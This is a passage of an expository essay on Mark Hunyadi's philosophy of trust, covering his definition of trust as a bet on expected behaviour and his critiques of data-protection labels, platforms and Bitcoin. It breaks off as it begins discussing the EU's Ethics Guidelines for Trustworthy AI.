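# Mark Hunyadi on whether artificial intelligence can be trusted

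## What Hunyadi means by trust

Mark Hunyadi is a French-language philosopher who has built a general theory of trust and used it to criticise digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). He was born in Geneva in 1960 to parents who had fled Hungary four years earlier, and early in his career he worked with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A 2021 interview in La Croix, *Le Covid nous invite à remettre la confiance au centre*, lists him as professor of social, moral and political philosophy at the Université catholique de Louvain (UCLouvain) in Belgium. He set out the theory at length in *Au début est la confiance* (2020), "In the beginning is trust", and more briefly in *Faire confiance à la confiance* (2023), "Trusting trust". He begins both books by complaining that social theorists from Hobbes to Habermas call trust indispensable but fail to define it.

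Hunyadi blames this neglect on what he calls nominalist individualism. The medieval nominalists, chiefly William of Ockham, held that general terms such as "humanity" are only names and that only individual things exist. They also held that God created the world by sheer will, bound by no prior order of purposes. Hunyadi argues that these two doctrines led to the modern picture of society as separate individuals, each led by a sovereign will and steering through life like a pilot in a cockpit. Trust looks like a threat to such individuals because it makes their success depend on something outside their control. The usual modern view is that they live together by making contracts. But contracts have to be kept, and Hunyadi reads the social contract theorist Hobbes's remark that trust is the only bond of contracts as an admission that trust comes first.

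Hunyadi's history runs from Ockham to Margaret Thatcher in a few pages, and he admits that it is a very rough outline. A reader can doubt all of it and still accept his definition of trust, which rests on an analysis of ordinary action.

### The oncoming driver

A driver on a two-way road meets a car coming the other way. She knows nothing about the other driver, who may be drunk, suicidal or distracted by a phone, but she drives on, usually without even wondering about it.

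The driver has an expectation of behaviour (*attente de comportement*), namely that the other car will keep to its side. She expects this as one expects a bridge to hold, not as one waits for a light to turn green. To show that this expectation is practical, Hunyadi imagines someone watching the traffic from a balcony. The spectator sees cars keeping to their side as a regularity, as a zoologist sees the habits of animals. Once he comes down and gets into his own car, he has to count on it. He cannot wait for others to act and then adapt to them, because if everybody did that nobody would move.

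So the driver acts as if the other car had already passed her safely. As Hunyadi puts it, the other driver's future action is the present of her own action. If the other car swerves, she will brake or steer away, but then she is reacting to something that has happened, and her first action has ended.

Nothing guarantees that the expectation will come true. A key that has opened the same door every day for fifteen years can snap in the lock. The driver commits herself before she knows the outcome, so driving on is a kind of bet. Hunyadi defines trust as this bet, "un pari sur les comportements attendus" (a bet on expected behaviour). If the driver wins, she simply completes what she was doing.

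A person who trusts need not feel that she is betting. Hunyadi says he is describing the logical structure of an action, not an event in anyone's mind. He points to surprise as evidence that this structure is present even in routine actions. A man climbing stairs lifts his foot for one more step, finds none and stumbles. His body had prepared for the step without his thinking about it. Hunyadi argues that the man could not have been surprised unless he had been expecting something.

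This is good evidence for the expectation but weaker evidence for the bet, since we normally speak of betting when a person could have declined.

### Neither belief nor calculation

For Hunyadi, trust includes belief but also requires staking something on it. A person can believe that a chair will hold him, but he trusts it when he sits on it. Hunyadi treats calculation in the same way. If a driver calculates that an oncoming car has a one-in-a-thousand chance of swerving, she risks only being wrong until she drives on and risks a collision.

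French distinguishes between having trust and giving it, and Hunyadi draws on this distinction. *Avoir confiance*, to have trust, describes a state of mind, such as my trust in a doctor I have not yet needed to consult. *Faire confiance*, literally to "do" trust, is the act of putting oneself in the doctor's hands. Hunyadi counts the state of mind as a disposition to make the bet, and he places it among the motivations to trust, along with habit, affection, promises, reputation, advertising and the calculation of risk. Labels that certify a product are also among these motivations. Hunyadi observes that efforts to "increase trust" can increase only the trust people have, because giving trust is an act that a person either performs or does not.

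Having separated trust from motivation, Hunyadi criticizes how sociology and economics understand trust. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann described trust as a mechanism that reduces social complexity, letting people decide although they cannot know what others will do. In *Les labels, « signes de confiance » ?*, a lecture given in Paris, Hunyadi (2018) agrees with Luhmann that social order depends on trust and that trust involves expectations which may fail. But he objects that Luhmann, as he reads him, then turns trust into a calculation of risk that makes up for missing knowledge. Luhmann's example was buying a used car, where only someone who decides to buy risks ending up with a wreck. Hunyadi thinks that Luhmann glimpsed the tie between trust and action in this example but failed to follow it up.

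Georg Simmel, an earlier German sociologist, called trust a hypothesis about future conduct, halfway between knowing and not knowing about another person. But a person can hold a hypothesis without acting on it. Hunyadi argues that Simmel mistook what we know about somebody, which is one source of trust, for trust itself.

Hunyadi uses the economist Oliver Williamson to represent those who treat trust as risk management. An employer may hire the wrong person, or a suitable one who then behaves badly. Williamson called the arrangements that protect against such opportunism "contractual safeguards", and Hunyadi says economists devised stock options for managers, loyalty cards for shoppers and ratings for online sellers in the same spirit. People call these trust devices, but Hunyadi argues that they rest on general mistrust, because they are meant to make disloyalty or dishonesty expensive.

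An economist could concede that estimating a risk differs from running it, since decision theory also makes that distinction and uses a bet as its stock example of running a risk. Hunyadi's better point is that most trust involves no estimate at all. When people start a car, they don't calculate the probability that the engine will turn over.

He makes this point against the AI researcher Yann LeCun in a digression in *Au début est la confiance*. LeCun had written that an eight-month-old who keeps throwing down a toy is learning the concept of gravity and developing a capacity for prediction. Hunyadi objects that the child is learning what to expect of things, and that prediction, in the sense of calculating from a model of the world, comes later and builds on these expectations. He doubts that anyone can translate expectations into an algorithm, because he thinks they exist only for the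 one who has them, but he leaves the question to scientists. This is a claim about the expectations machines would need to have to reproduce human intelligence, and it has no bearing on whether a person can trust a machine.

### The alarm clock

Many philosophers would object to Hunyadi's chair example because they distinguish trust from reliance, which is counting on something to work. They say I rely on my alarm clock but trust a friend, because a friend who breaks a promise betrays me, while a clock that fails to ring only makes me late and annoyed. French has no exact word for reliance, and Hunyadi reports with some impatience that these theorists borrow the English word to exclude things like alarm clocks from trust.

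Annette Baier in the United States and Michela Marzano in France base the distinction on vulnerability, which they treat as the mark of real trust. For Baier, trusting someone means counting on that person's good will, which exposes us in a way that relying on an appliance cannot, because only a person can turn against us. Hunyadi acknowledges that most theorists of trust hold this view, and that psychology, morality and ordinary language all support it.

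He nevertheless rejects the contrast. Someone who relies on an alarm clock to wake up and someone who relies on a butcher for dinner are both betting on behaviour that they expect but that may not happen. The bets differ in their objects and expectations, but they share a structure, which he calls trust. A butcher, unlike an alarm clock, has at least implicitly taken on the duties of a trade, but Hunyadi considers this a difference of degree.

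Hunyadi replies that betrayal goes with a particular kind of expectation, which people create by giving their word. A professional who cheats or breaks the rules of the trade is at fault, but does not betray anyone in the way a promise-breaker does. If he is right, people's failures can be either betrayals or mere disappointments, so the distinction between the two does not match the one between persons and things. The 2023 book treats vulnerability similarly, as one aspect of trust that is prominent when people knowingly put themselves in each other's hands and hardly noticeable when they walk down a street.

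A follower of Baier could answer by narrowing the concept of trust and saying that we merely rely on butchers too. The dispute would then be partly about the word "trust". Baier wanted to understand a moral relation between people, and the alarm clock is a distraction from that. Because Hunyadi wants to know what anyone must presuppose in order to act, leaving the clock out looks arbitrary for his purpose. His arguments show that a single concept can cover both cases, but not that the narrower concept is mistaken.

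The choice of definition matters a good deal when the thing trusted is software. Hunyadi's definition requires only that the person who trusts expects something and acts on that expectation. The thing trusted needs no intentions. In the La Croix interview, he says that people who choose hotels and restaurants online have only to trust the algorithms. He was talking about digital technology in general, but his definition implies that a person who acts on the expected behaviour of an AI system trusts it.

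### Things, persons, institutions

Trust has a single structure but involves different kinds of expectation. People expect physical things to be stable and to behave as they did last time. They expect the floor to hold and the switch to turn on the light. The Covid-19 pandemic made this trust visible by disturbing it. For a while, people had to wonder whether it was safe to touch a door handle, and when they used gloves or hand gel, they had to trust those instead. Hunyadi concludes that trust can move from one object to another but cannot disappear.

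We have more kinds of expectations of people. Some depend on the situation. Strangers queuing in a shop, for example, expect ordinary civility and are indignant when someone pushes in. Others depend on a role, as when people buy bread from a baker without asking about the baker's character. In promises and contracts, the parties themselves state what each may expect of the other. Hunyadi disagrees with some philosophers who have wanted to derive social order from promising. He argues that a promise fixes an expectation, and that to make one a person must already know that conduct can be expected and that expectations can fail. He adds that affection and power often override these expectations. A friend may go along with a bad plan for the sake of the friendship, and a soldier obeys an officer because of rank.

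With institutions, people bet mainly on rules. Hunyadi argues here against the American political theorist Russell Hardin, who took trust between persons as his model. According to Hunyadi, Hardin left out both institutions and road traffic, which is Hunyadi's main example. Hardin held that citizens do not know the individuals in a government well enough to trust them, and can at most predict what the government will do from its past behaviour. Hunyadi replies that such predictability is itself a justified expectation of behaviour. Someone who saves money is betting on how the currency will behave, whether or not they arrived at the bet by induction. Hunyadi also sees the anonymity of institutions as an advantage, because rules are more reliable when they do not depend on the motives of whoever applies them.

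The reply is effective against the claim that trust in institutions is a confusion, but less so against the worry about knowledge. A saver who knows little about a central bank may be making a poor bet, even if we call it trust.

Hunyadi also distinguishes three levels of awareness in trust. He calls trust without awareness *fiance*, reviving a French word that the Académie française already considered dated in 1694. Someone who walks without thinking about the ground trusts it in this way. Trust becomes conscious when the expectation comes to mind, often after a surprise, and the person goes ahead knowing that it may not be met. Latent trust is trust in a background framework such as the law, which shoppers do not think about until someone steals a bag.

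In the 2020 book Hunyadi uses *fiance* to translate the English "reliance". He accepts the phenomenon his opponents describe but distinguishes it from trust differently. His opponents hold that we rely on things and trust people. Hunyadi holds that we can have *fiance* towards anything, including a person, a currency or a floor, and that it differs from conscious trust in attention. It would follow that someone who sets an alarm clock with some misgiving, because it failed the day before, has moved to conscious trust in the clock.

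### If every step is trust

Hunyadi accepts that on his definition all action rests on trust. He says nobody can give up trust the way one might give up alcohol. The obvious worry is that if every step on a staircase counts as trust, calling it trust tells us nothing about the person climbing. A hiker who crosses a rotten footbridge in terror because the forest behind her is on fire has bet on the planks just as much as one who strolls across a sound bridge. Most people would say that only the second hiker trusts the bridge.

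Hunyadi's text supports two answers to whether trust excludes doubt. In the traffic example, he writes that the driver would have stopped if she had had a doubt, which suggests that it does. But he defines conscious trust as going ahead while aware of the uncertainty. The second statement fits his definition of trust better, and it implies that the frightened hiker does trust.

The definition also doesn't restrict whose expectations count. A burglar who breaks in on Sunday morning because the family is always at church then is acting on behaviour he expects, and he will be in trouble if it doesn't occur. Under the definition, he trusts the family. Hunyadi could explain why this is odd. He notes that expectations between people are often normative, so that those who break them deserve reproach, and a burglar has no right to reproach a family for staying at home. But Hunyadi doesn't make this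 a condition of trust, and he couldn't do so without excluding trust in the floor and the alarm clock.

Hunyadi's definition separates what people do from what they feel or say in a survey. A patient who declares complete confidence in her surgeon but then cancels the operation has not trusted in his sense, and neither has a consumer who admires a certificate but buys nothing. This distinction is useful in a field where "trust" regularly means all of these at once. But the definition cannot support claims about more or less trust overall. When Hunyadi says elsewhere that digital technology reduces the need for trust, he has to mean certain kinds of trust, in other people or in one's own experience, because someone who acts through a machine is still betting on something.

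The definition also doesn't settle whether a bet is a good one. Hunyadi imagines a man who jumps off the Eiffel Tower, declaring that he can fly, and calls this misplaced trust. It is still trust, because the man jumped. It is misplaced because air can't hold him up, which he could have learned before he climbed the tower.

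## Quality labels for data services

On 8 March 2018 Hunyadi applied his definition of trust to quality labels in a lecture at the Institut Mines-Télécom in Paris. His hosts, a research group called the Chair Values and Policies of Personal Information (VP-IP), were launching *Signes de confiance* ("Signs of trust", 2018), by Levallois-Barth, Khatchatourov and colleagues. The book is about labels that companies display to show that they handle personal data properly. Hunyadi used its title for his lecture, adding quotation marks and a question mark. Despite the disagreement, he had become an associate member of the Chair by March 2021, when its professors compared his theory with practical cases, according to the Chair's *In the beginning is trust* (2021).

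### What a label certifies

*Signs of trust* (Levallois-Barth, Khatchatourov and colleagues, 2018), the English edition of the book, lists about a hundred labels, 75 of them European. To obtain one, a company asks a certifier to compare its practices with written criteria, which may come from data protection law, technical standards or a trade association's own code. Some certifiers audit the company, while others accept its answers to a questionnaire. The certificate lasts between one and five years.

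Many labels certify less than customers might think. By October 2017 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, had awarded 93 labels. Of these, 79 went to training courses or auditing procedures, so they did not cover how the holders handled their own customers' data. TRUSTe, a large American certifier, confirmed that a company had a privacy policy but not that the policy was good. A French label for the ethics of algorithms, created in 2016, had no holders.

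Certifiers design their logos for the public, but companies request the labels and usually pay for them. Other companies may also take more notice of the labels than consumers do. Some law firms and consultancies told Levallois-Barth and colleagues that a CNIL label had helped them attract clients, especially when they bid for public contracts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect two months after the lecture, gave companies another reason to seek certification. A certificate helps a company show that it complies with the regulation, and authorities must consider certification when deciding on fines.

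At the launch, Levallois-Barth (2018) argued that companies and citizens both needed such signs. Companies found it hard to prove their good faith in terms the public understood, and citizens had almost nothing to go by when choosing a service. She cited a survey from June 2017 in which 76% of internet users said a data protection label would influence their browsing habits.

### The purchase

Hunyadi's criticism rests on his distinction between trust and the motivation to trust. A label gives a customer information that may make the bet look safer and so encourage her to take it, but she trusts the service only when she buys it or signs up. Hunyadi concludes that the purchase is the real sign of trust, and that labels are signs of reliability ("signes de fiabilité"). He treats computer security the same way. Better data protection makes a program more reliable and may encourage people to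 buy it, but buying it is the act of trust.

The word *fiabilité* was already in use in this field. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says in *la protection des donnees personnelles revisitee* that seals help users judge the *fiabilité* of an internet service. The economists who contributed to the book likewise call labels signals of trustworthiness. They could easily accept Hunyadi's correction by reading "signs of trust" as "signs that invite trust".

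The 76% in the survey were predicting their own motivation, which is poor evidence that labels actually lead people to sign up for services. One holder of a CNIL training label said no customer had ever mentioned choosing the firm because of it. People also sign up every day for services that have no label, and by Hunyadi's definition they trust those services.

Even calling a label a "sign of reliability" can be too generous, because customers may see it on companies that nobody has recently checked. Levallois-Barth and colleagues report that between 2007 and 2013 TRUSTe renewed the certificates of 1,000 companies without checking them again, for which the US Federal Trade Commission imposed a $200,000 penalty in 2014.

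### Who certifies the certifier

A label is a piece of information, so a customer can ask whether it is reliable. That depends on the organisation that issued it. The organisation gets its standing from some authority, the authority relies on its experts, and somebody had to assess the experts too. Hunyadi says this goes on to infinity. He agrees it is a problem that consumers cannot see how these bodies gain their standing. But he argues that full transparency would not remove the difficulty, because a customer who could see the whole chain would still find each body relying on another.

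Real schemes work much like this. A company that wants the European label EuroPriSe picks a legal expert and a technical expert from a register. EuroPriSe admits experts to the register after a three-day training course and a report on a practice case. Its certification authority reviews their findings, and an advisory board that includes people from the German and French data protection authorities monitors the label's quality. Under the GDPR, private certifiers must themselves be accredited by a data protection authority or a national accreditation body, and the accreditation body must in turn follow an EU regulation and an international standard.

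Armen Khatchatourov, a philosopher who wrote the book's opening chapter, had noticed a similar problem with algorithms. Ordinary users cannot examine an algorithm, so they would have to trust third parties to do it. Levallois-Barth and colleagues call the result a "spirale infinie de légitimation des acteurs", an endless spiral in which one party vouches for another. Khatchatourov wanted people to look into how this vouching works. Hunyadi thinks the spiral is part of trust itself. He says we can move within the circle of bets but cannot get out of it.

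### Hobbes's billiard balls

Hunyadi concludes from the regress that trust is the elementary social bond and that contracts cannot replace it. He finds support in Hobbes, who, according to Hunyadi, tried to model society on Galileo's physics. In this model, individuals are like billiard balls that obey only the principle of inertia, which for them means self-preservation. They rationally choose to make a pact with one another and submit to a sovereign.

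Hobbes writes in *De Cive* that a person tied by a contract "is trusted, (for Faith only is the Bond of Contracts)". Hunyadi thinks that Hobbes had to bring in this trust from outside his own premises, which treat people like billiard balls, and billiard balls cannot trust each other. Hobbes also needed it, because those who break trust break the pact and return to the war of all against all.

The point also applies to certification, since private certifiers usually sign a service contract with the company they assess. The contract commits the certifier to do its work, but the company and everyone who later relies on the label still have to count on the certifier to honour it.

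A follower of Hobbes could reply that fear of punishment keeps people to their contracts once a sovereign is in place. Hunyadi has good answers to this. People would have to count on the sovereign to punish, and there is no sovereign yet when they make the original pact. Both answers depend on his broad definition of trust, under which counting on punishment is a bet like any other. They do not show that people need good will towards each other, and they do not justify Hunyadi's further claim that every individualist account of the social bond is false. Traders who care only about their own profit also bet on each other's behaviour, and an individualist can easily describe what they do.

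### Whether the regress matters

Labels can be useful despite the regress, and Hunyadi never says otherwise. A driver relies on her brakes, on the mechanic who serviced them and on whoever trained the mechanic, yet it can still be sensible for her to drive. Similarly, a customer needs only some reason to choose one cloud service over another, and a fallible inspector can give her one. But the regress does mean that no certificate, however good, can remove the need to trust someone.

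The image of a chain also leaves out outsiders who check the certificates. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University looked at 2,417 websites with TRUSTe certificates and found that 134 had invalid privacy policies for their cookies, in the coded form that browsers read. The researchers were outside TRUSTe's chain of certification and did not have to take its word for anything. They still had to trust their own software and colleagues, so they remained inside Hunyadi's circle, but they could find out that a particular bet was a bad one.

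The quality of a certification scheme therefore depends on practical matters, namely whether the certifier loses income when a client fails certification, whether it makes surprise visits and whether the public hears about offenders. The schemes that Levallois-Barth and colleagues studied differed widely on these points. The CNIL announced its checks in advance and had never withdrawn a label. The French e-commerce federation FEVAD kept its sanctions secret. The rules of the Belgian label BeCommerce required a bailiff to pick a fifth of the holders at random each year for surprise checks. A customer can learn more about which labels deserve her attention from these differences than from the regress, which affects all the labels equally.

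Data services are in one respect a harder case than Hunyadi's example of the road. A driver learns within seconds whether the oncoming car has kept to its side, but someone who hands over personal data may never learn how the company used it. The company itself may not know whether the data are safe. Yahoo said it discovered only in 2016 that thieves had taken the details of more than a billion accounts in 2013. Economists call a product a credence good when buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it.

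The best defence of labels starts from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 finding that a market can disappear when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Reading the terms of service doesn't solve this problem, because they are long and hard to understand, and customers can only accept or refuse them as a whole. A label can help if it is expensive to obtain, because customers can then take the expense as a pledge of good practice. The EuroPriSe label costs at least about €40,000, even for something as narrow as a biometric product. But this works only if customers know what the label cost, and few people in France had even heard of the CNIL's labels.

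Nothing in this defence conflicts with Hunyadi's account, in which such evidence counts among the motivations to trust.

### Rating people

Hunyadi's other objection is moral. He sees labels as part of a wider habit of rating everything, which the French jurist Alain Supiot calls "governance by numbers". Airlines ask for a rating after a flight, and telephone companies after a call. Hunyadi also mentions "Nosedive", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which people constantly score one another. He thinks labels add to this habit by placing a kind of numerical insurance between a person and what she wants. If the practice spread to every purchase and service, he says, society would resemble a termite mound, where everyone follows a path laid out in advance.

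Hunyadi judges this development by how people treat one another. A customer who takes a plumber at his word treats him as someone she can count on, although she knows he may let her down. Hunyadi thinks this makes the plumber worthy of trust. If she relies on a third party's rating instead, or threatens him with a bad review, she treats him as a supplier with a function to perform. Hunyadi says this reduces him to his usefulness. Trust does not disappear, but people try to bypass it wherever they can.

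Hunyadi takes one part of this criticism from Khatchatourov, who wrote that outside bodies now prescribe "rational" behaviour to users where social habit once guided them. Khatchatourov worried that users bear the blame for bad choices even though others drew up the options, and that they may stop judging for themselves. Hunyadi is more concerned with the person on the other side of the transaction. He adds that labels, by working on people's motivation, automate the step into trust but not trust itself.

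The objection is strongest when people are being rated, and most labels on data services do not rate people. An auditor who inspects a cloud provider's servers does not demean anybody. Most of these labels do not involve a score, because a company either meets the criteria or fails to. Hunyadi treats labels and personal ratings as stages of a single process, but data protection law sometimes restricts such ratings. Levallois-Barth and colleagues cite a French case from 2008, about a website where people could rate teachers without being their pupils, as an example of unfair data collection.

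Hunyadi's definition of trust cannot support the objection by itself either, since trusting an alarm clock does not involve respecting its dignity. To explain why it is wrong to treat a plumber as a mere supplier, Hunyadi needs a further premise about what people owe to one another. That premise is plausible, but it does not make every kind of certification wrong. A patient does not insult a surgeon by checking her licence, but might well do so by giving her a star rating after every appointment, because the surgeon would then be working under a permanent threat. Hunyadi's complaint about replacing a person's word with a threat applies much better to star ratings than to licences, and a label that an auditor grants for two or three years is more like a licence.

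Hunyadi does not ask anyone to give up labels. He says he isn't nostalgic for the days when people fetched their eggs from the farm, and he concedes that social complexity may make the "dictatorship of numbers" inevitable. He ends the lecture by asking whether we want a world in which we all label each other. A person can answer no and still want an auditor to inspect the company that stores her medical records.

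## Bitcoin, platforms and the avoidance of trust

Ratings appear again in the last chapter of *Faire confiance à la confiance* (2023), where Hunyadi treats them as part of a much larger change. People now find their way, talk to friends and deal with public offices through digital devices. Hunyadi is more struck by how machines have come between people and the world than by the worry, which commentators have voiced since the industrial revolution, that machines will replace people. He reasons that if trust is part of everything people do in the world, whatever comes between them and the world must affect trust.

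The chapter is about digital technology in general, and AI by name has only a small place in it.

### Why digital tools spread

Digital technology has spread through democracies and dictatorships with hardly any resistance from citizens. Hunyadi doubts that economics or geopolitics can fully explain this, and looks instead at the individual user. He gives the commonplace answer that digital tools are convenient (*pratique*), meaning that they get people what they want for the least mental, physical and material effort. He calls their attraction "libidinal", in the old sense of desire in general. In his view, the industry treats its users as creatures who want to click rather than as people who can judge.

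The tools are also useful to the companies that supply them. Hunyadi follows Shoshana Zuboff, whose book on "surveillance capitalism" describes how companies collect far more data than their services need. Companies record how people type, how many exclamation marks they use and how their faces move, because these traces help to predict what people will do next. Zuboff calls the excess data "behavioural surplus", and the companies sell predictions based on it. Hunyadi concludes that digital tools have a double purpose, and that for the first time in history people use tools whose makers designed them for something else. That is too strong, since free newspapers have long informed their readers while selling their attention to advertisers, though they could not watch readers so closely.

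Hunyadi then turns to AI, a term he puts in quotation marks. He says that this prestigious notion amounts here to a "vaste programme commercial d'appropriation des données" (a vast commercial programme for appropriating data). The word "here" limits the claim, since the description suits a system that predicts which advertisement someone will click on, but hardly one that looks for tumours in X-rays.

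In the 2020 book, Hunyadi borrows an example of the double purpose from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. The American insurer Allstate developed an algorithm to estimate how likely each customer was to look for a cheaper policy online. It then raised premiums for those who were unlikely to look, profiting from their preference for convenience.

To explain why people put up with this, Hunyadi turns to the German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse, a leading figure for the protest movements of the 1960s. Freud had argued that social life requires people to redirect the energy of their drives from direct satisfaction towards acceptable ends, which he called sublimation. Marcuse thought modern industry was reversing this process by making more and more satisfactions immediately available. He called this "repressive desublimation" because people kept satisfied by the existing system have little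 reason to imagine a different one. Hunyadi thinks the idea fits digital technology even better than the industrial goods Marcuse knew. His evidence is that people kept sharing their lives on Facebook and Instagram after the Cambridge Analytica scandal and Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance.

People may have stayed for other reasons, such as having friends there. Hunyadi also says that digital systems have become the only way to get many goods and services, and someone who has to register on a website to get a service has not been seduced by it. Convenience is a better explanation of why people started using these tools than of why they cannot leave.

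### Securing desire

Hunyadi sums up the effect on trust in three theses. The first is that digital technology offers users a way to make sure their desires will be satisfied. He finds this wish in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, which says that people want to enjoy things more than once and so try to secure the satisfaction of their future desires. Someone who compares hundreds of ratings before booking a hotel, for example, is trying to rule out disappointment.

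In 2020 Hunyadi distinguished two ways in which platforms help a user choose. They suggest things like those she has already chosen, so that she clicks without thinking, and they show her what many other people liked, so that she feels safe. Both spare her the effort of forming an opinion. He says that calculation is replacing judgement, though he grants that she still has to judge which review sites and comments to believe.

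Hunyadi explains the difference between judgement and calculation in a footnote on AI. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before the US Congress in April 2018, he forecast, according to Hunyadi, that within five to ten years AI would solve the problem of fake news by telling reliable information from the rest. Zuckerberg may have promised less. The Times of Israel's *Zuckerberg*, a report on the hearing, quotes him giving that time span for tools that could detect hate speech. The Washington Post took the forecast to cover Facebook's problems more widely, including fake news.

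Hunyadi replies that every statement in a fake story may be true, and that the falsehood often lies in a causal connection the story only implies. To decide whether one event caused another, a person must use judgement and consider several perspectives, which he holds statistical calculation cannot do in principle. He cites the American researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who wrote in 2018 that the task would require an entirely new kind of AI, able to discover ideas and the relations between them. His own example is the sentence "If the Americans had not landed, Europe would have been under Hitler's boot", and he asks how a calculation could show that it points to a plausible cause.

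Events have overtaken the forecast and part of the reply. In 2026, language models, which learn from statistical patterns in text, can split an article into its separate claims, search for sources on each and explain why a suggested cause does not follow. They can also discuss what might have happened without the Normandy landings. They still make mistakes, but machines can clearly do this kind of work. Hunyadi could answer that a machine that gives the right explanation has still not judged anything. That would be a point about what judgement is, and an editor who wants to know whether a story is misleading does not have to settle it.

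His remarks on readers have lasted better. Later in the book, Hunyadi says that people accept a story because it flatters what they already think, and he calls such stories sugar for the brain. A better fact-checker is of little use to someone who doesn't want the facts. Hunyadi wrote in 2020 that looking something up is only a small bet, and that the real bet comes when a person acts on what she has found. This implies, though he does not say so, that a reader who does want the facts trusts an AI fact-checker mainly when she acts on its verdict.

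### Bitcoin

The second thesis is that digital technology tends to avoid the need for trust. Hunyadi's main example is Bitcoin, a digital currency that works without banks. Thousands of computers keep copies of a single record of payments, the blockchain, and check every new payment against it. Falsifying the record would take so much computing power that it would not be worth the cost. According to Hunyadi, Bitcoin's designers saw the need to trust banks and central banks as a drawback and set out to remove it. He says the same of electronic authentication, which lets a company confirm who a customer is without taking her word for it.

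Hunyadi thinks these devices replace trust rather than strengthen it. He calls the result a "baisse tendancielle du taux de confiance", a tendency for the rate of trust to fall, which echoes Marx's law about the rate of profit. He means that people need trust less, because automatic procedures now do what used to depend on somebody keeping their word. He insists that he is not claiming people have become more suspicious.

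Bitcoin is a weaker example of avoiding trust than it looks. Hunyadi acknowledges that a blockchain prevents fraud only for people who already trust the system as a whole. The network's computers can establish that a buyer owns her bitcoins and has not already spent them, but not that the seller will send the bicycle she has paid for. She is betting on the seller just as she would if she had sent cash, and no bank can reverse the payment if the bicycle never arrives. If she keeps her savings in bitcoin, she is also betting on its future value.

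### Where the trust goes

Hunyadi writes that trust is becoming useless, but he adds that it does not disappear. People transfer it from one another to the technical system that connects them. On a sales platform, he says, the exchange now takes place between the user and the platform far more than between buyer and seller.

In the 2020 book, Hunyadi treats an online shopper's click as an act of trust. She expects the article to match its description and to arrive, but she finds out whether the seller was honest only when she opens the parcel. After enough successful purchases she stops thinking about the risk, and her conscious trust becomes *fiance*, the unreflective kind. She also comes to depend on machines and networks she does not understand. Drawing on the philosopher Laurent Jaffro, Hunyadi connects this with the graphical interfaces that made personal computers popular. Icons and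 the mouse let people use a computer without knowing how it worked, with a trust he calls blind, and this gave power to those who did know.

Under Hunyadi's definition of trust, every action is a bet, so people who have only moved their trust elsewhere cannot need less of it overall. He sometimes suggests that the bets have become smaller because the procedures are safer, but safer bets still require trust. He is also inconsistent about security. In 2020 he wrote that it cannot take the place of trust, but in the conclusion of the 2023 book he writes that it has.

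The claim that the need for trust is falling is consistent with the claim that trust is being transferred only if the first claim is about what Hunyadi calls "natural" relations of trust, chiefly those between people. But then the phrase "a falling rate of trust" is misleading, because the change is in what people trust.

Even the narrower claim is open to doubt. Some platforms lead people to trust strangers in ways that used to be rare, such as sleeping in their spare rooms. The platform may have checked the host's identity, but the guest is still alone in the house with him. Isaac (2021) argues in *Digital technology, confidence and trust* that the digital world first imitated the traditional mechanisms of trust and then gradually produced its own, while fraud and identity theft reduced people's confidence. On that view, people have to keep producing trust online, and they need it as much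 as before. Hunyadi offers no measurements that would decide the question.

Hunyadi welcomes the shift of trust from persons to institutions, so he cannot consistently object to moving trust away from persons in itself. His better objection to platforms is that they serve two purposes and their users see only one. Citizens, by contrast, know what a court is for and can complain when it serves private interests. This objection would hold even if trust between people had not declined.

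### Incident and betrayal

The transfer of trust also changes how people experience failure. When they count on a technical system instead of a person, they risk an incident rather than a betrayal. Hunyadi describes such an incident as "vite excusé, réparé, dédommagé" (quickly excused, repaired, compensated). He thinks people see even fraud and hacking mainly as technical problems with technical solutions, and that this is why cybersecurity has grown so much. A customer whose parcel goes missing fills in a form and gets her money back, perhaps without wondering who the seller was.

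This is true of many small failures but not of the large ones. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Congress looked for the people responsible rather than treating the matter as a fault in the software. Scientific American's *Can AI Really Solve Facebook’s Problems?* (2018) reports that legislators questioned Zuckerberg for two days about his company's privacy policies and the misuse of its platform, and that he apologised.

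Hunyadi's theory can account for this, because he ties betrayal to expectations that people create by giving their word. A company that tells users what it will do with their data has given its word, and users may feel betrayed if it does something else, even when the technology hides the people who made the promise. The same would hold for AI, although he does not discuss this. A wrong answer from a chatbot would be an incident, but it could become a betrayal if the company had given customers its word that it had tested the system for exactly that error.

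### Automatic pilot

Hunyadi's third thesis is that digital technology tends to put society on automatic pilot. People who could once take a wrong turning and wander now follow the route on a satellite navigation (GPS) screen. They cannot continue with an online form until they have filled in every box. He compares freedom online to freedom in a supermarket, where customers can pick any product but cannot stop being customers. He claims, without suspecting a secret plot, that the behavioural expectations that guide people's actions now come from machines, and less and less from experience or from agreement with others.

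In the example of the oncoming car, a behavioural expectation was something the driver presupposed about the other car, but with the online form it is something the designers require of the user. Hunyadi can connect the two because he thinks that growing up in a society means learning to meet other people's expectations. But a person can obey a form without trusting it very much, and the form is objectionable because of the power of those who wrote it.

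Rules that people have not chosen do not always threaten their freedom. Drivers did not write the highway code, yet Hunyadi presents it as helping them get where they want to go. But citizens can change the highway code through their representatives, while users have no such say over a platform. Hunyadi comes close to this point in his conclusion, where he calls for a transnational institution that could decide what kind of digital society people want, which he thinks protecting individual rights cannot do.

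In the conclusion, Hunyadi also warns of political damage. He writes that democracy needs citizens willing to look for the truth together, and that digital technology encourages them to treat their own desires as facts that others must satisfy. He gives the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as an example. Digital technology may have contributed to the attack, but he does little to separate its influence from other causes of political division.

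Hunyadi does not think that automation will take over everything. He places his hopes in experiences that digital technology has not yet colonised, such as dancing, love and meeting face to face, because they remind people that another way of living is possible. He also includes trust, and here too he must mean trust between people.

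## The EU guidelines on trustworthy AI

Hunyadi complains that modern democracies can do little except defend individual rights, and his usual example is the European Union. The EU has also built its AI policy around the phrase "trustworthy AI", so that policy is a good test of both his definition of trust and his criticism of rights.

### What the guidelines require

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members came from universities, companies and civil society. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. According to the group, AI is trustworthy when it is lawful, ethical and robust (meaning that it does not cause accidental harm). The guidelines deal mainly with ethics and robustness, not the law. They start from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability)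 and derive seven non-binding requirements from them.

| Requirement | What the experts ask for |
|---|---|
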